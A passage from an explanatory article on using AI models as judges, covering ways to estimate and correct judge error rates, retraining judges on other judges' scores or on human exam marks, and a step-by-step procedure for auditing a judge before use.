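The veto's results suggest that its error rates vary depending on which model it is judging. In fact, 86.5% of GPT-4's comments were valid, but at its average error rates the veto would approve about 92% of them. That would be an error of more than five points, and the largest error the paper reports is 2.8. The veto must therefore have judged GPT-4's comments more accurately than its average rates imply.

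### Labelling a sample from the new system

Shen and colleagues combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels of the new system's outputs, so they do not need to borrow the judge's error rates from another system. They use maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all of these verdicts and labels most probable.

With few labels, the most probable error rates can be unrealistic, so the researchers restrict them to a plausible range. For example, if the judge catches 4 of the 15 invalid outputs in the labelled sample, they restrict its TNR to between about 17% and 42%. This is a 75% credible interval, assuming every TNR was equally likely before seeing the data. More labels make the range narrower. If the true rate lies outside the range, the final estimate will be biased.

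The researchers tested the method on toxic-comment classification and on unsafe chatbot replies. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that treat all outputs alike. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence, and estimating error rates separately for each group, lowered it by up to about 30%. The typical error falls by a smaller percentage, because mean squared error squares the errors. At best, a typical error of 5 percentage points would fall to about 4.8 with the basic method and 4.2 with the grouped one.

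The method needs new labels for every system, while the regression can reuse old ones, but the method is the safer choice when a new system may fail in new ways. Neither method changes the judge's verdicts, so a developer may learn that 7% of the outputs are invalid and still not know which ones.

### Retraining the judge

Retraining can improve the verdicts themselves. Keeman and Keeman retrained Gemma-4-26B to create aipsy-judge. They trained it on a weighted average of the three commercial judges' scores, with different weights for each quality. For empathy, the weights were 60% for Claude, 25% for GPT and 15% for Gemini. The table shows how well the model agreed with this average before and after training, where 1 is perfect agreement.

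| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Recognising a crisis | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Handling a crisis | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Keeping healthy boundaries | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Giving safe advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Of the five separate qualities, training improved three (recognising a crisis, empathy and crisis handling) and made two slightly worse (boundaries and advice).

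The judge recognised 92% of the crises in the blend's scores. It still missed about half of the replies that the blend marked as failures, but most of these 335 misses concerned boundaries and only 34 involved crisis handling. Gemini had given the self-harm reply 5 for crisis handling, while aipsy-judge gave it 2.5.

The final version took three attempts. The first left out the crisis verdict on nearly every reply. The second included it but judged advice and boundaries too harshly, because the researchers had tripled the number of failures in the training data and most of them concerned those two qualities. For the third, they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

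The table measures agreement with a blend of AI judges, so it can't show how well the new judge agrees with people. A model trained this way also tends to learn any errors that all its teachers share. All three commercial judges missed that the self-harm reply lacked real empathy, so no weighting of their scores could train the new judge to detect it.

Habibullah and colleagues instead trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers marked by humans from the two exams, then tested them on students whose work was not in the training data. The models' average error fell from 5.5 points to 1.9 on the computer-vision exam and from 8.0 to 3.4 on the machine-learning exam. Llama-3.1-8B had been the worst of the five on both exams, but after training it was about as accurate as the others. The harsh preamble, which had ruined several of these models' grading, now changed their average error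 by at most about 0.3 points.

The improvement carried over only partly to an exam the models had not been trained on. Models trained only on the computer-vision exam had an average error of 5.4 points on the machine-learning exam, compared with 8.0 without training and 3.5 when trained on the machine-learning exam itself. Both exams came from one university, so another course might need its own labels.

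### How to audit a judge before using it

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, they need to check that it works on their own task. The following procedure draws on the studies above.

1. Define what counts as valid work, and have at least two experts label the same outputs independently. How often they disagree shows how much agreement to expect from a judge.

2. Collect about 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs from the systems that the judge will grade. With 100 invalid outputs, the standard error of the TNR is at most five percentage points. If only 2% of outputs fail, a random sample would need about 5,000 outputs to contain that many, so the developer may have to add known failures from earlier use. Taking only failures that the judge has already flagged would make its TNR look much too high.

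3. Include invalid outputs that look successful, such as a report with a confident but false conclusion. Add a few blank answers and reference answers, as Lin did. A judge that gets these wrong isn't ready to use, but getting them right proves little.

4. Run the judge with the exact prompt and settings it will have in use, then repeat the test with a few reasonable changes in wording. Habibullah and colleagues recommend this because one prompt can hide a serious weakness. Count missing or unreadable verdicts separately.

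5. Report the TPR and TNR separately, with their margins of error, and break them down by type of error and by system. If the judge gives marks, report the average offset from the experts as well as the average size of the error. Flash-Lite's average errors were similar under lenient and strict instructions, but it marked students about 4 points too high with one and 5 points too low with the other.

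6. If the results lead to a new prompt, pass mark or veto threshold, test it on labelled outputs that played no part in choosing it.

7. Repeat the audit whenever the judge model, its prompt or the system it grades changes. Giving the old and new judges the same labelled outputs makes small differences easier to detect. If the new judge catches 15 failures that the old one missed, and misses 5 that the old one caught, the net gain of 10 is a little more than twice what chance would typically produce. Add recent failures to the set as well, because an improved system may fail in ways that the old examples don't cover.
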